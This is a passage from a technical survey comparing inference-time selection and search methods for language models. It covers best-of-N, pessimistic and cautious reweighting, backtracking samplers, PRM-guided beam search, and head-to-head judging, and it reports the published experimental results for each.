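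In a synthetic test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the reward model agree with the true reward except among its top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at the best temperature earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. A second test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward. Whenever the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature reached the peak and stayed there. When a small reward model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best setting was not to select at all.

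The need for true rewards is a limitation, but less severe than it sounds. A developer can pay for human labels or an expensive judge once, to calibrate the setting, and then use the cheap reward model for every later prompt. But the calibration may not hold for prompts unlike those in the sample. A strength that works for easy questions may be too high for hard ones, where the reward model makes more mistakes.

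### A stricter penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that a KL penalty guards poorly against scoring errors on rare texts. Suppose one text has probability 0.0001 under the base model and scores 10, while every other text scores 0. At $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution multiplies the rare text's weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and returns it 69% of the time. A mistaken score on that one text would therefore make most of the outputs wrong.

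Their alternative starts from a bound on how much such errors can cost. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on text $y$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the texts that a rule returns satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{q}{\pi}\,\Delta\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\Big(\frac{q}{\pi}\Big)^{2}\right]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\Delta^2\big]}$$

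The last factor is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary texts, which training can keep small. The selection rule controls the other factor, which becomes huge when the rule makes a rare text common. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, $\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[(q/\pi)^2]-1\big)$. The best rule under this penalty is

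$$q(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text's weight now grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially, and texts below the cut-off get no weight. In the example, the rule returns the rare text about 0.1% of the time at $\beta=1$. For the three beams, treated as equally likely, the cut-off at $\beta=1$ is 0.25, and the rule picks them 62%, 38% and 0% of the time.

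The algorithm, called InferenceTimePessimism, has four steps:

1. Sample $N$ texts from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cut-off at which the average weight of these texts is 1.
3. Sample $N$ more texts one at a time, accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the program accepts none of them, return one further sample without selection.

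The gentler weights also require fewer samples. If rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to $R_{\max}/\beta$. Simulating the KL-tilted distribution with the same accept-or-reject method can take a number that grows like $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. When $R_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, the gentler weights need tens of samples, while the KL-tilted distribution can need tens of thousands.

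Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$, the algorithm's average true reward never drops below a certain level however large $N$ gets, a guarantee that best-of-N lacks. The average reward can still decline towards that level if it starts higher. A developer can therefore set $N$ by the compute budget and tune only $\beta$, whereas in best-of-N, $N$ determines both how much compute the search uses and how strongly it favours high scores.

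The experiments favour one method less clearly than the theory does. Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini as the base model and compared the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry questions in a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics (MATH). Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single unselected answer.

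| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

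Pessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six points on the other tests, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers picked its best $\beta$ and left best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N gave worse answers than no selection. With LLAMA-RM, pessimism did no better than best-of-N on any of the three tests.

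Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks with right-or-wrong answers make the method's advantage hard to see. The ideal rule for such tasks spreads its choices over all the correct answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is then already close to optimal. They didn't test tasks that grade the quality of a whole proof, which might show a larger difference between the methods.

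### Marking down unfamiliar texts

A chi-squared penalty limits how far the whole output can move, without asking which unusual texts the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative, since it holds back an excellent unusual answer as firmly as a misleading one. (Block is also an author of the earlier paper.) Their method, called caution, adjusts the score of each text separately:

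$$\hat r_{\text{caution}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the reward model's internal representation of the text at one of its layers, and $P$ is a small extra network that tries to predict it. The researchers train $P$ on ordinary responses from the base model, which requires prompts but no labels. $P$ predicts accurately for texts like those and poorly for unfamiliar ones, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar a text is. Caution still maximises, because the program returns the text with the highest score, but that score already includes a deduction for uncertainty.

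The tests used a base model with 3 billion parameters, the OASST reward model and up to 512 candidates. The extra network was trained only on GSM8K prompts. The table shows accuracy at the best number of candidates and at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
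| Familiarity alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline at 512 candidates and raised the peak by 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5%. The 15.5% gain compares caution's best result with the reward model's result at 512 candidates. When both use 512 candidates, the gain is 9.6 points, or about 13%.

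Choosing the most familiar text without using the reward model beat the reward model's best result on all three tests. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it also beat caution. On those tasks the reward model's score made the choices worse at large $N$, and caution only weakened that effect. The gains may also come partly from formatting. The paper's example of a response that caution rejects is wrong, but it also omits the required answer line, which typical responses include. A preference for familiar text will favour answers in the expected format, whether or not their reasoning is better.

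Accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.0% when the extra network predicted the reward model's own representation, but at most 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network, as in the older technique that inspired the method. A larger predictor was more accurate in training but selected slightly worse candidates, apparently because it could predict unfamiliar texts too.

### Small errors over a long text

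The methods above all choose among finished texts. A program could instead sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, if it knew the right value for every prefix. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses $V(z)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's completions of a prefix $z$, which is the log-average-exponential before the logarithm. If the program multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by the value of the prefix it would create, then rescales the results to add up to 1, it gets exactly the tilted distribution's probabilities. In practice the program has only a learned estimate of $V$, and the paper shows that small errors in it can accumulate.

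In their first example, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. The correct procedure would write a and b equally often. Suppose the estimate is exact, except that it is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in a. The program then writes a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters the difference is hard to notice. Over 10,000 letters the text contains about 5,240 a's, while the correct procedure would almost never produce more than 5,200. Every text is still acceptable, but the texts are less varied because the program almost never writes most of the ones it should.

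In another example, errors in the value estimate lower the reward. The base model writes random zeros and ones, the reward is the share of ones, and at the chosen temperature the tilted distribution writes a one 73% of the time. The estimate is correct but one token late, so it never reflects the token the program is choosing. Every estimate is within a factor of two of the true value, but the program gets no guidance and writes ones half the time, as the base model would alone.

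### How beam search can fail with exact values

Beam search can fail even with a perfect value function. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where each text is a string of $H$ zeros and ones, and all strings are equally likely under the base model. A text that starts with 1 has a reward of ½. A text that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise.

With $H=20$ and the temperature from their construction, about 0.08, every prefix that starts with 1 has a value of 512. Up to the halfway point, every prefix that starts with 0 has a value of about 257, because the high reward is twice the low one but only one ending in 1,024 earns it. Beam search keeps the prefixes with the highest values. At ten tokens there are 512 prefixes that start with 1, so a search with 512 beams or fewer has dropped every prefix that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of ½.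 For texts of 40 tokens, the search would need more than 524,288 beams to avoid this.

In this example, sampling from the tilted distribution returns a perfect text one time in three, and the average reward is about two thirds. Ten samples would include a perfect text 98% of the time. Sampling can therefore be better at finding the highest-reward text than a method that tries to maximise the score. The result depends on the temperature, because at a low enough $\beta$ the value approaches the best reachable reward and beam search succeeds. Rohatgi and colleagues also note that beam search does better than sampling in some other cases.

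### Random backtracking

Their remedy is to let the program erase tokens. The algorithm, VGB, treats writing as a random walk on the tree of all prefixes. From the current prefix $z$ it can add a token or delete the last one, with these weights:

- adding token $a$ has weight $\pi(a\mid x,z)\,\hat V(z,a)$, the base model's probability times the estimated value of the longer prefix;
- deleting the last token has weight $\hat V(z)$, the estimated value of the current prefix.

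If the estimates are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to the value of the current prefix, so the program moves forwards and backwards equally often. If instead the estimate for the current prefix is 0.6 but its continuations average 0.2, the program deletes the last token with probability $0.6/0.8$, or 75%. Later estimates can therefore correct earlier ones that were too high. In the example with delayed values, the missing information reaches the token it concerns in this way.

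Errors in the estimates for unfinished prefixes affect how long the walk takes to settle, but they don't distort the final distribution over finished texts. If we multiply the weights at each prefix by the base model's probability of writing that prefix, the weight for moving from a prefix to a longer one equals the weight for moving back, so in the long run the walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished text has only one connection, to the prefix one token shorter, and that connection's weight is the text's base-model probability times its exponentiated reward. The walk therefore visits finished texts in the proportions given by the tilted distribution.

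The argument assumes exact rewards for finished texts. If these come from a reward model, VGB samples faithfully from the distribution tilted by that model, including its mistakes. VGB protects against errors in prefix values, whereas pessimism and caution address errors in the reward itself. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the number of steps the basic version needs to return a finished text of $H$ tokens grows roughly as $H^3$, provided the value estimates are within a constant factor of the truth. Under weaker assumptions, they guarantee only that VGB isn't far less likely to return the texts typical of the tilted distribution than that distribution would be.

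The most detailed test used strings of balanced brackets. The researchers trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then gave it the beginning of a string containing only round brackets. The model completed it correctly 2.8% of the time. Each method generated 3,000 completions using the same learned value function. In these tests, VGB stopped at the first finished text.

| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Average steps |
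|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token sampling, no backtracking | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 4 tokens at each step | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
| Best of 8 tokens at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 tokens at each step | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Someone who needs one correct string would do best with the greedy choice among eight tokens, which was more accurate than VGB and took about a third of the steps. But it kept producing the same 18 strings, and only one string when choosing among 32 tokens per step, while VGB's output stayed varied. The version of VGB with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, came close to the best accuracy in far fewer steps. But in a separate comparison, the momentum version matched the target distribution no better than sampling without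 backtracking.

Backtracking also helped without a trained value function. A small language model asked for a sentence without the letter e succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. The standard method blocks any token that would add an e, so it can start a word that can't be finished without one. In one case it wrote "hamburgars". VGB can backtrack and try another word, and GPT-4o-mini rated its sentences more coherent. In writing test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer than plain sampling to the right mix of lengths and did about as well on variety.

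Two papers from late 2026 develop the idea. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* applies backtracking to systems that generate continuous data by repeatedly removing noise. In a two-dimensional test with large errors in the intermediate scores, the distance to the target fell from 2.78 after 512 samples to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 reached with exact scores. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* samples reasoning steps from a tilted distribution without backtracking, and limits the number of attempts per step. The method reached that limit in about 46% of steps under mild guidance and up to 71% under strong guidance. In those steps it made an approximate choice instead. The paper proves that the error from this approximation shrinks quickly as the limit rises.

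### What restraint costs

All these methods add something to tune or train. Soft best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism require setting a temperature as well as the number of candidates, caution needs an extra network and a weight, and HedgeTune needs true rewards. The best $\beta$ for InferenceTimePessimism depends on how accurate the reward model is on the given prompt, which the user usually doesn't know. Caution seems the least sensitive to tuning. On GSM8K, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave almost the same accuracy, where 1 means ignoring the reward model.

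The larger drawback is the reward lost when the reward model is right. If the scores of 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3 are accurate, soft best-of-n at $\beta=1$ earns 0.36 less reward on average than taking the top beam. And if the rare text that scores 10 really is excellent, the chi-squared rule almost never returns it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably can't over-optimise, but acknowledges that it may be too conservative in practice.

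*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts its selection rule to how the candidates' scores are distributed in each case. If very high scores are rare, it behaves much like best-of-N, and if the distribution has a long upper tail, it selects more cautiously. This makes sensible use of information the program already has, but the scores alone can't show whether a candidate far above the rest is a mistake or a rare success.

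A program can also use the score as a guide while writing and maximise only when choosing among finished texts. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that best-of-N over enough VGB samples can match the average reward of the tilted distribution when each finished text is either right or wrong and the program can check which. In the bracket test, two independent VGB samples would include at least one correct string 99.5% of the time.

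## Whether scores given early predict the finished text

Best-of-N needs a scorer that can judge finished texts. Beam search also needs one that can judge openings, because their scores determine which texts the base model finishes. People who prune midway think early scores are accurate enough that the compute saved outweighs the harm from pruning mistakes, while people who score only finished texts disagree.

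If a good prefix scores too low, the search drops it along with every text that would have continued from it, and no later score can bring it back. Later scores can still expose a bad prefix that scored too high, but until the search drops it, it uses compute and takes a place that a better beam could have had. With four beams, one overrated beam wastes about a quarter of the compute during that time, and a few overrated beams can push out every good one.

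*Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how a prefix's score can be too high or too low. If the model that completed the training prefixes is stronger than the base model used in the search, a prefix can score high even though the base model is unlikely to finish it correctly. A prefix can also score too low because the few sampled completions happened to fail.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

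Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided search with repeated sampling, in which the base model writes complete solutions independently. They tested two language models with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, and guided the search with either value models trained on final outcomes or process reward models. Guided search did better with few samples, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew, and repeated sampling eventually overtook it. The researchers attribute this to scorers that misrank candidates, which causes the search to prune every valid path.

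The result of such a comparison can depend on how success is measured. Coverage is the share of problems where at least one finished solution is right, whichever solution the program returns. This measure favours repeated sampling, because independent solutions vary more than beams that share an opening. The extra variety improves the returned answer only if the program selects a right solution. When Tran and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 32 solutions per problem, at least one was right for 67.0% of problems, averaged over four tests, but the highest-scoring solution was right for only 52.6%.

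### Accuracy of the answer that the program returns

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of the chosen answer on 23 sets of problems, using one language model and one process reward model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens written, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
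| Greedy choice among 6 continuations per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy choice among 20 continuations per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search with 4 beams | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

Beam search generated more than twice as many tokens as best-of-8 without improving accuracy. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of partial solutions, has the base model complete them, and uses the scores of the completed solutions to decide where to explore next. Its average is low because of one set of science questions, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, tree search would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, though tree search would still use about eleven times as much compute. Pruning doesn't always take more compute than best-of-8. The greedy search with six continuations generated a third fewer tokens and was only about one point less accurate.

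Tran and colleagues found similarly close results with 32 candidates. Beam search scored 52.1% to best-of-N's 52.6% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 46.8% to 45.2% with Phi-4-mini. Beam search generated about 40% more tokens with both models.

The type of base model seems to matter more. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports results on MATH-500 for best-of-64 and for a beam search with eight beams and eight continuations per beam.

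| Base model | Best-of-64 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 82.8% |

Beam search won with all four ordinary models and lost with the two R1 models, which learned from a model that reasons at length. A likely reason is that long reasoning contains mistakes that the model later corrects. A low score for the mistake can make the search drop a solution before the model corrects it.

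Park and colleagues also tried sampling fewer continuations when the estimated chance of success was high. With R1-Llama, this cut the number of generations by 60% and raised accuracy from 70.2% to 85.4%. With fewer candidates, the scorer had fewer chances to pick a bad one, although part of the gain may come from the improved scorer used in that version.

### How much the early scores reveal

Cinquin and colleagues found that scores near the end of a solution correlated with its correctness at about 0.5. Ten steps earlier, the correlation was about 0.37. They attribute the decline to the reward model, but some decline is unavoidable because the ending is still uncertain at the earlier step. The same applies to the consistency rates that Xie and colleagues measured. Suppose half of all prefixes lead to a right answer 80% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Even scores that matched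 these probabilities exactly would correlate with the outcomes at only 0.22.

A more direct test is whether a process reward model is calibrated, meaning that prefixes it scores at 0.8 lead to right answers 80% of the time. Park and colleagues checked this by having each base model complete every prefix many times. With a leading process reward model, the average gap between score and success rate was 10 to 28 percentage points on MATH-500, depending on the base model. On recent papers from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it was 24 to 51 points. The scores were mostly too high, especially for weak base models and hard problems, partly because the scoring doesn't take into account which language model will finish the solution.

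Beam search uses only the order of the scores, so poor calibration doesn't necessarily harm it. The harm comes when the scorer overrates some beams more than others.

Calibration matters more when a program uses scores to decide how many samples to take. A prefix that succeeds half the time needs seven completions for a 99% chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds 10% of the time needs 44. If the scorer gives the second prefix a 50% success rate, the program stops at seven completions and has only a 52% chance of success. Park and colleagues retrained the scorer's output layer to predict measured success rates, including a cautious lower estimate. This brought the average gap between predicted and measured rates on AIME below 10 points. But weak models solve almost no AIME problems, so a scorer can look well calibrated there just by predicting failure every time.

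### The same scorer in both roles

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* gives the clearest evidence that a scorer can be good at judging finished texts and bad at pruning. The method treats a partial solution as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For each new step $t$, the scorer estimates a probability $a_t$ that the step breaks a valid solution and a probability $b_t$ that it repairs an invalid one. The probability that the solution is valid then becomes

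$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-a_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,b_t$$

If the solution was valid with probability 0.9, and the new step has a 0.2 probability of breaking a valid solution and a 0.1 probability of repairing an invalid one, the new probability that the solution is valid is 0.73. Because each such value depends on all the earlier ones, a label on the final answer also trains the estimates for earlier steps.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with the same small base model, Qwen3-1.7B. The best-of-N column averages five searches with 8 to 128 samples. The number above each beam search column is how many continuations the search sampled for each of its four beams.

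| What the scorer learned from | Best-of-N | Beam search, 4 | Beam search, 8 | Beam search, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Final outcomes only | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Both, without propagation | 78.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| Both, with propagation | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Large-scale step labels (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM) | 79.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |

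The base model was right 65.8% of the time with a single attempt. Using the scorer trained only on step labels to choose among finished solutions raised accuracy by ten points, but using it to prune unfinished ones lowered accuracy below that of a single attempt. The choice of scorer changed best-of-N accuracy by at most 3.9 points, but it changed beam search accuracy by 18.4 points with 12 continuations.

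Tripling the number of continuations improved results with the propagation scorer by 3.8 points. Results with the other scorers changed by less than two points, and one got worse. A wider search produces more good steps, but they help only if the scorer gives them high scores.

In another test, the researchers did not use final-outcome labels to train the estimates for earlier steps. Best-of-N accuracy fell by 0.5 points, while beam search accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Removing the possibility of repair took away another kind of information and lowered beam search accuracy by 3.3 points. So training on what happens later in a solution matters much more for pruning partial solutions than for choosing among finished ones. The table doesn't show which search is better overall, because the two used different amounts of compute.

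### How a dead end can outrank every good prefix

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse pruning mathematically. They call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. (Taken literally, almost any prefix qualifies, since a language model could always start again, so in practice the continuation has to be reasonably likely.) The score of a prefix is its true value plus a bias and a random error:

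$$\hat V=V+\text{bias}+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_t^2)$$

The errors are independent, and their standard deviation $\sigma_t$ is largest early in the text. Suppose a step produces $n_+$ viable prefixes and $n_-$ dead ends. Let $\gamma$ be the largest lead, after bias, that any viable prefix has over any dead end, measured in standard deviations of the error. Then for any cut-off $c$,

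$$P(\text{a dead end scores highest})\ge\Phi(c)^{n_+}\Big[1-\Phi(c+\gamma)^{n_-}\Big]$$

where $\Phi(c)$ is the probability that an error is below $c$ standard deviations. The first factor is the chance that the errors of all the viable prefixes are below the cut-off. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one dead end has an error above $c+\gamma$, which is enough to overcome the lead.

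Suppose only one prefix is viable, and its true value is two standard deviations above that of every dead end. We can then calculate how often a dead end scores highest.

| Number of dead ends | Chance that one of them scores highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 15 | 41% |
| 63 | 62% |

Keeping several beams helps because the search then loses the viable prefix only if enough dead ends outrank it to fill every beam. With 15 dead ends, keeping four beams lowers the chance of losing it from 41% to 11%.

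Small risks also accumulate over a long solution. If a search has a 5% chance of losing its last viable prefix at each step, it keeps one through 20 steps only 36% of the time. In the model, scoring errors shrink as the text gets longer, so the risk at a single step may fall, but the total risk can only grow.

The table assumes that only one prefix is viable however many are sampled, which describes a bad step by a weak base model. If instead one prefix in 16 is viable, 64 candidates include four viable ones on average. With exactly four, the chance that a dead end scores highest is about 20%, half the chance with 16 candidates and one viable prefix. Independent errors therefore don't always make a wider search riskier. Sampling more prefixes helps less with errors that similar prefixes share, because more samples of the same kind repeat the mistake.

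### Keeping a varied set of high scorers

The rule that Joo and Klabjan propose, maximin search, addresses shared errors. Instead of keeping the $m$ prefixes with the highest scores, it keeps the set $S$ of $m$ prefixes that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}K_{ij}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of prefix $i$, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1, measured from the reward model's internal representations. If errors vary smoothly between similar prefixes, the second term is the largest total error the set could have, and $B$ sets how large the errors may be. The rule therefore maximises the worst-case total value of the set, hence its name.

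Suppose the search can keep two of three prefixes. Two are near-copies, with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 and a similarity of 0.95. The third scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. With $B=0.3$, the near-copies have a combined value of $1.79-0.59=1.20$, while the 0.90 prefix and the third have a combined value of $1.70-0.44=1.26$, so the search keeps the more varied pair. Below about $B=0.18$, it would keep the near-copies. The program lacks the true values needed to calculate $B$, so it estimates $B$ from how much the scores vary within each solution.

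The method needs no extra training and adds about 0.3% to the running time with 16 candidates. On MATH-500, it improved on both ordinary approaches.

| Base model and number of candidates | Best-of-N | Score-guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
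| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Joo and Klabjan report average gains of 17% to 35% over score-guided beam search, and better results than the other methods in 14 of 16 settings, though four of the 14 are ties. The percentages are relative and depend heavily on two AIME exams with 30 questions each. In one setting, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is a relative gain of about 100% but only between one and two more correct answers. Averaging the published results over the four tests gives relative gains of 28% and 26% for the two base models with 16 candidates, and only 3% and 9% with 64. On GSM8K and MATH-500, which are much larger, the average gain was about two percentage points.

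A second experiment supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores for 100 problems. Score-guided beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, and maximin search lost 1.4%.

### Searching wider early, or going back

If early scores are the least reliable, a search could keep more beams at the start. *PRM-BAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this beam annealing. Its search starts with 12 beams, drops one after each 30-token block, and never goes below two. A ten-block answer requires generating 75 blocks, compared with 80 for best-of-8.

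Hu and colleagues chose this schedule partly because their reward model's training loss was higher for early steps. The higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model's early predictions are worse. The model learns to predict success rates, and even a perfect prediction of a 50% rate has a higher loss than a perfect prediction of 95%, so the loss would be higher early on if outcomes were more uncertain there. They also found that success rates varied more between early prefixes, so an early choice can matter more as well as being harder to make.

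On four image question-answering tests, beam annealing averaged 62.4%, compared with 61.5% for best-of-8 and 61.2% for greedily choosing among eight continuations at each step. The gain over best-of-8 is small, but the two methods used the same scorer and similar compute.

A search could also sample more continuations where scores seem unreliable, but this has worked less well so far. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes using a second model to predict when scores are unreliable. Its predictions were accurate on new examples similar to the training data, but the search method only matched ordinary beam search on instruction-tuned models and lowered accuracy on reasoning models.

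Tran and colleagues instead make pruning reversible. Their program saves the text and score of every prefix it has written, so that it can return to one later. But if it always extends the highest scorers, it never returns to an older prefix it has passed over, because that prefix stays behind them in the ranking. They therefore rank only a random part of the pool each time, so that the overrated prefixes are sometimes absent. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy from 51.6% to 54.7% and used slightly fewer tokens.

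Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of permanently deleting prefixes. Two versions of a search drew prefixes at random, favouring high scores, and wrote almost the same number of tokens. The version that could return to old prefixes averaged 53.8% across the four tests, and the version that couldn't averaged 51.1%. On MATH-500, the largest test, the difference was 1.5 points.

### What would settle the question

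A decisive experiment would compare the accuracy of the returned answer at equal compute. That compute should include the text beam search generates and then discards, which a count of finished solutions would miss. It should also include scoring, since beam search calls the reward model at every step.

The scorers should share a starting model and training data, but each search should have one trained for its task. Hu and colleagues found that the scorer's training changed which search did better. With a scorer trained only on finished answers, best-of-8 reached 59.8% and beam annealing 58.1%, but beam annealing came out ahead when they added partial answers to the training data.

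The experiment would also need more problems than most of these studies used. If two methods get different results on 10% of problems, the difference between their scores on a 500-problem test has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than several of the differences above. Detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors would take about 4,000 problems. Results for ordinary and reasoning models should be reported separately, because an average could hide opposite effects.

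## Whether head-to-head judgments beat separate scores

Comparing beams head to head usually takes more computation than scoring them separately, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to better choices. Whether it does depends partly on where the separate scores come from. A trained scalar reward model outputs a number with many decimal places and almost never gives two texts the same score. A prompted judge is a general language model asked for a score, perhaps out of 10 or 100, and its scores often tie. Most of the studies below test prompted judges, so their results may not hold for trained reward models.

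### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference ratings over many prompts. Suppose a judge scores two responses to an easy prompt and two to a hard one.

| Response | True quality | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first response | 0.9 | 85 |
| Easy prompt, second response | 0.8 | 90 |
| Hard prompt, first response | 0.3 | 30 |
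| Hard prompt, second response | 0.2 | 35 |

The correlation is 0.97, yet the judge gives the worse response a higher score on both prompts. Its scores show which prompt is easier, which doesn't help a program choose between responses to the same prompt.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average score and average rating. Choosing the response with the highest score found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice.

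Easy comparisons can hide this weakness. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the original four responses. A small pilot was closer to ordinary best-of-N because one language model wrote all four responses to each of 24 prompts. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had an overall correlation of 0.70, but recovery was only 2%.

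A better judge can solve much of the problem with separate scores alone. On the same sample of 500 prompts, recovery from separate scores ranged from 19% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge to 69% with GPT-5.2.

### What comparisons add when marks tie

GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores in the main test. Two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the highest score, so the final choice among them was random. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses head to head.

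| | Separate marks | Head-to-head comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when it picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery when choosing between two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the marks tied although the reference ratings differed. The comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of these ties, with 78.5% accuracy. Across the pairs, accuracy was 66% when the ratings were close and 94% when they were far apart. This is the best evidence for comparisons, because the same model marked and compared the same pairs. It shows that the judge could often detect a difference that its marks didn't reflect.

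The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge had to choose one of four responses after comparing all six pairs.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate marks | Recovery with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

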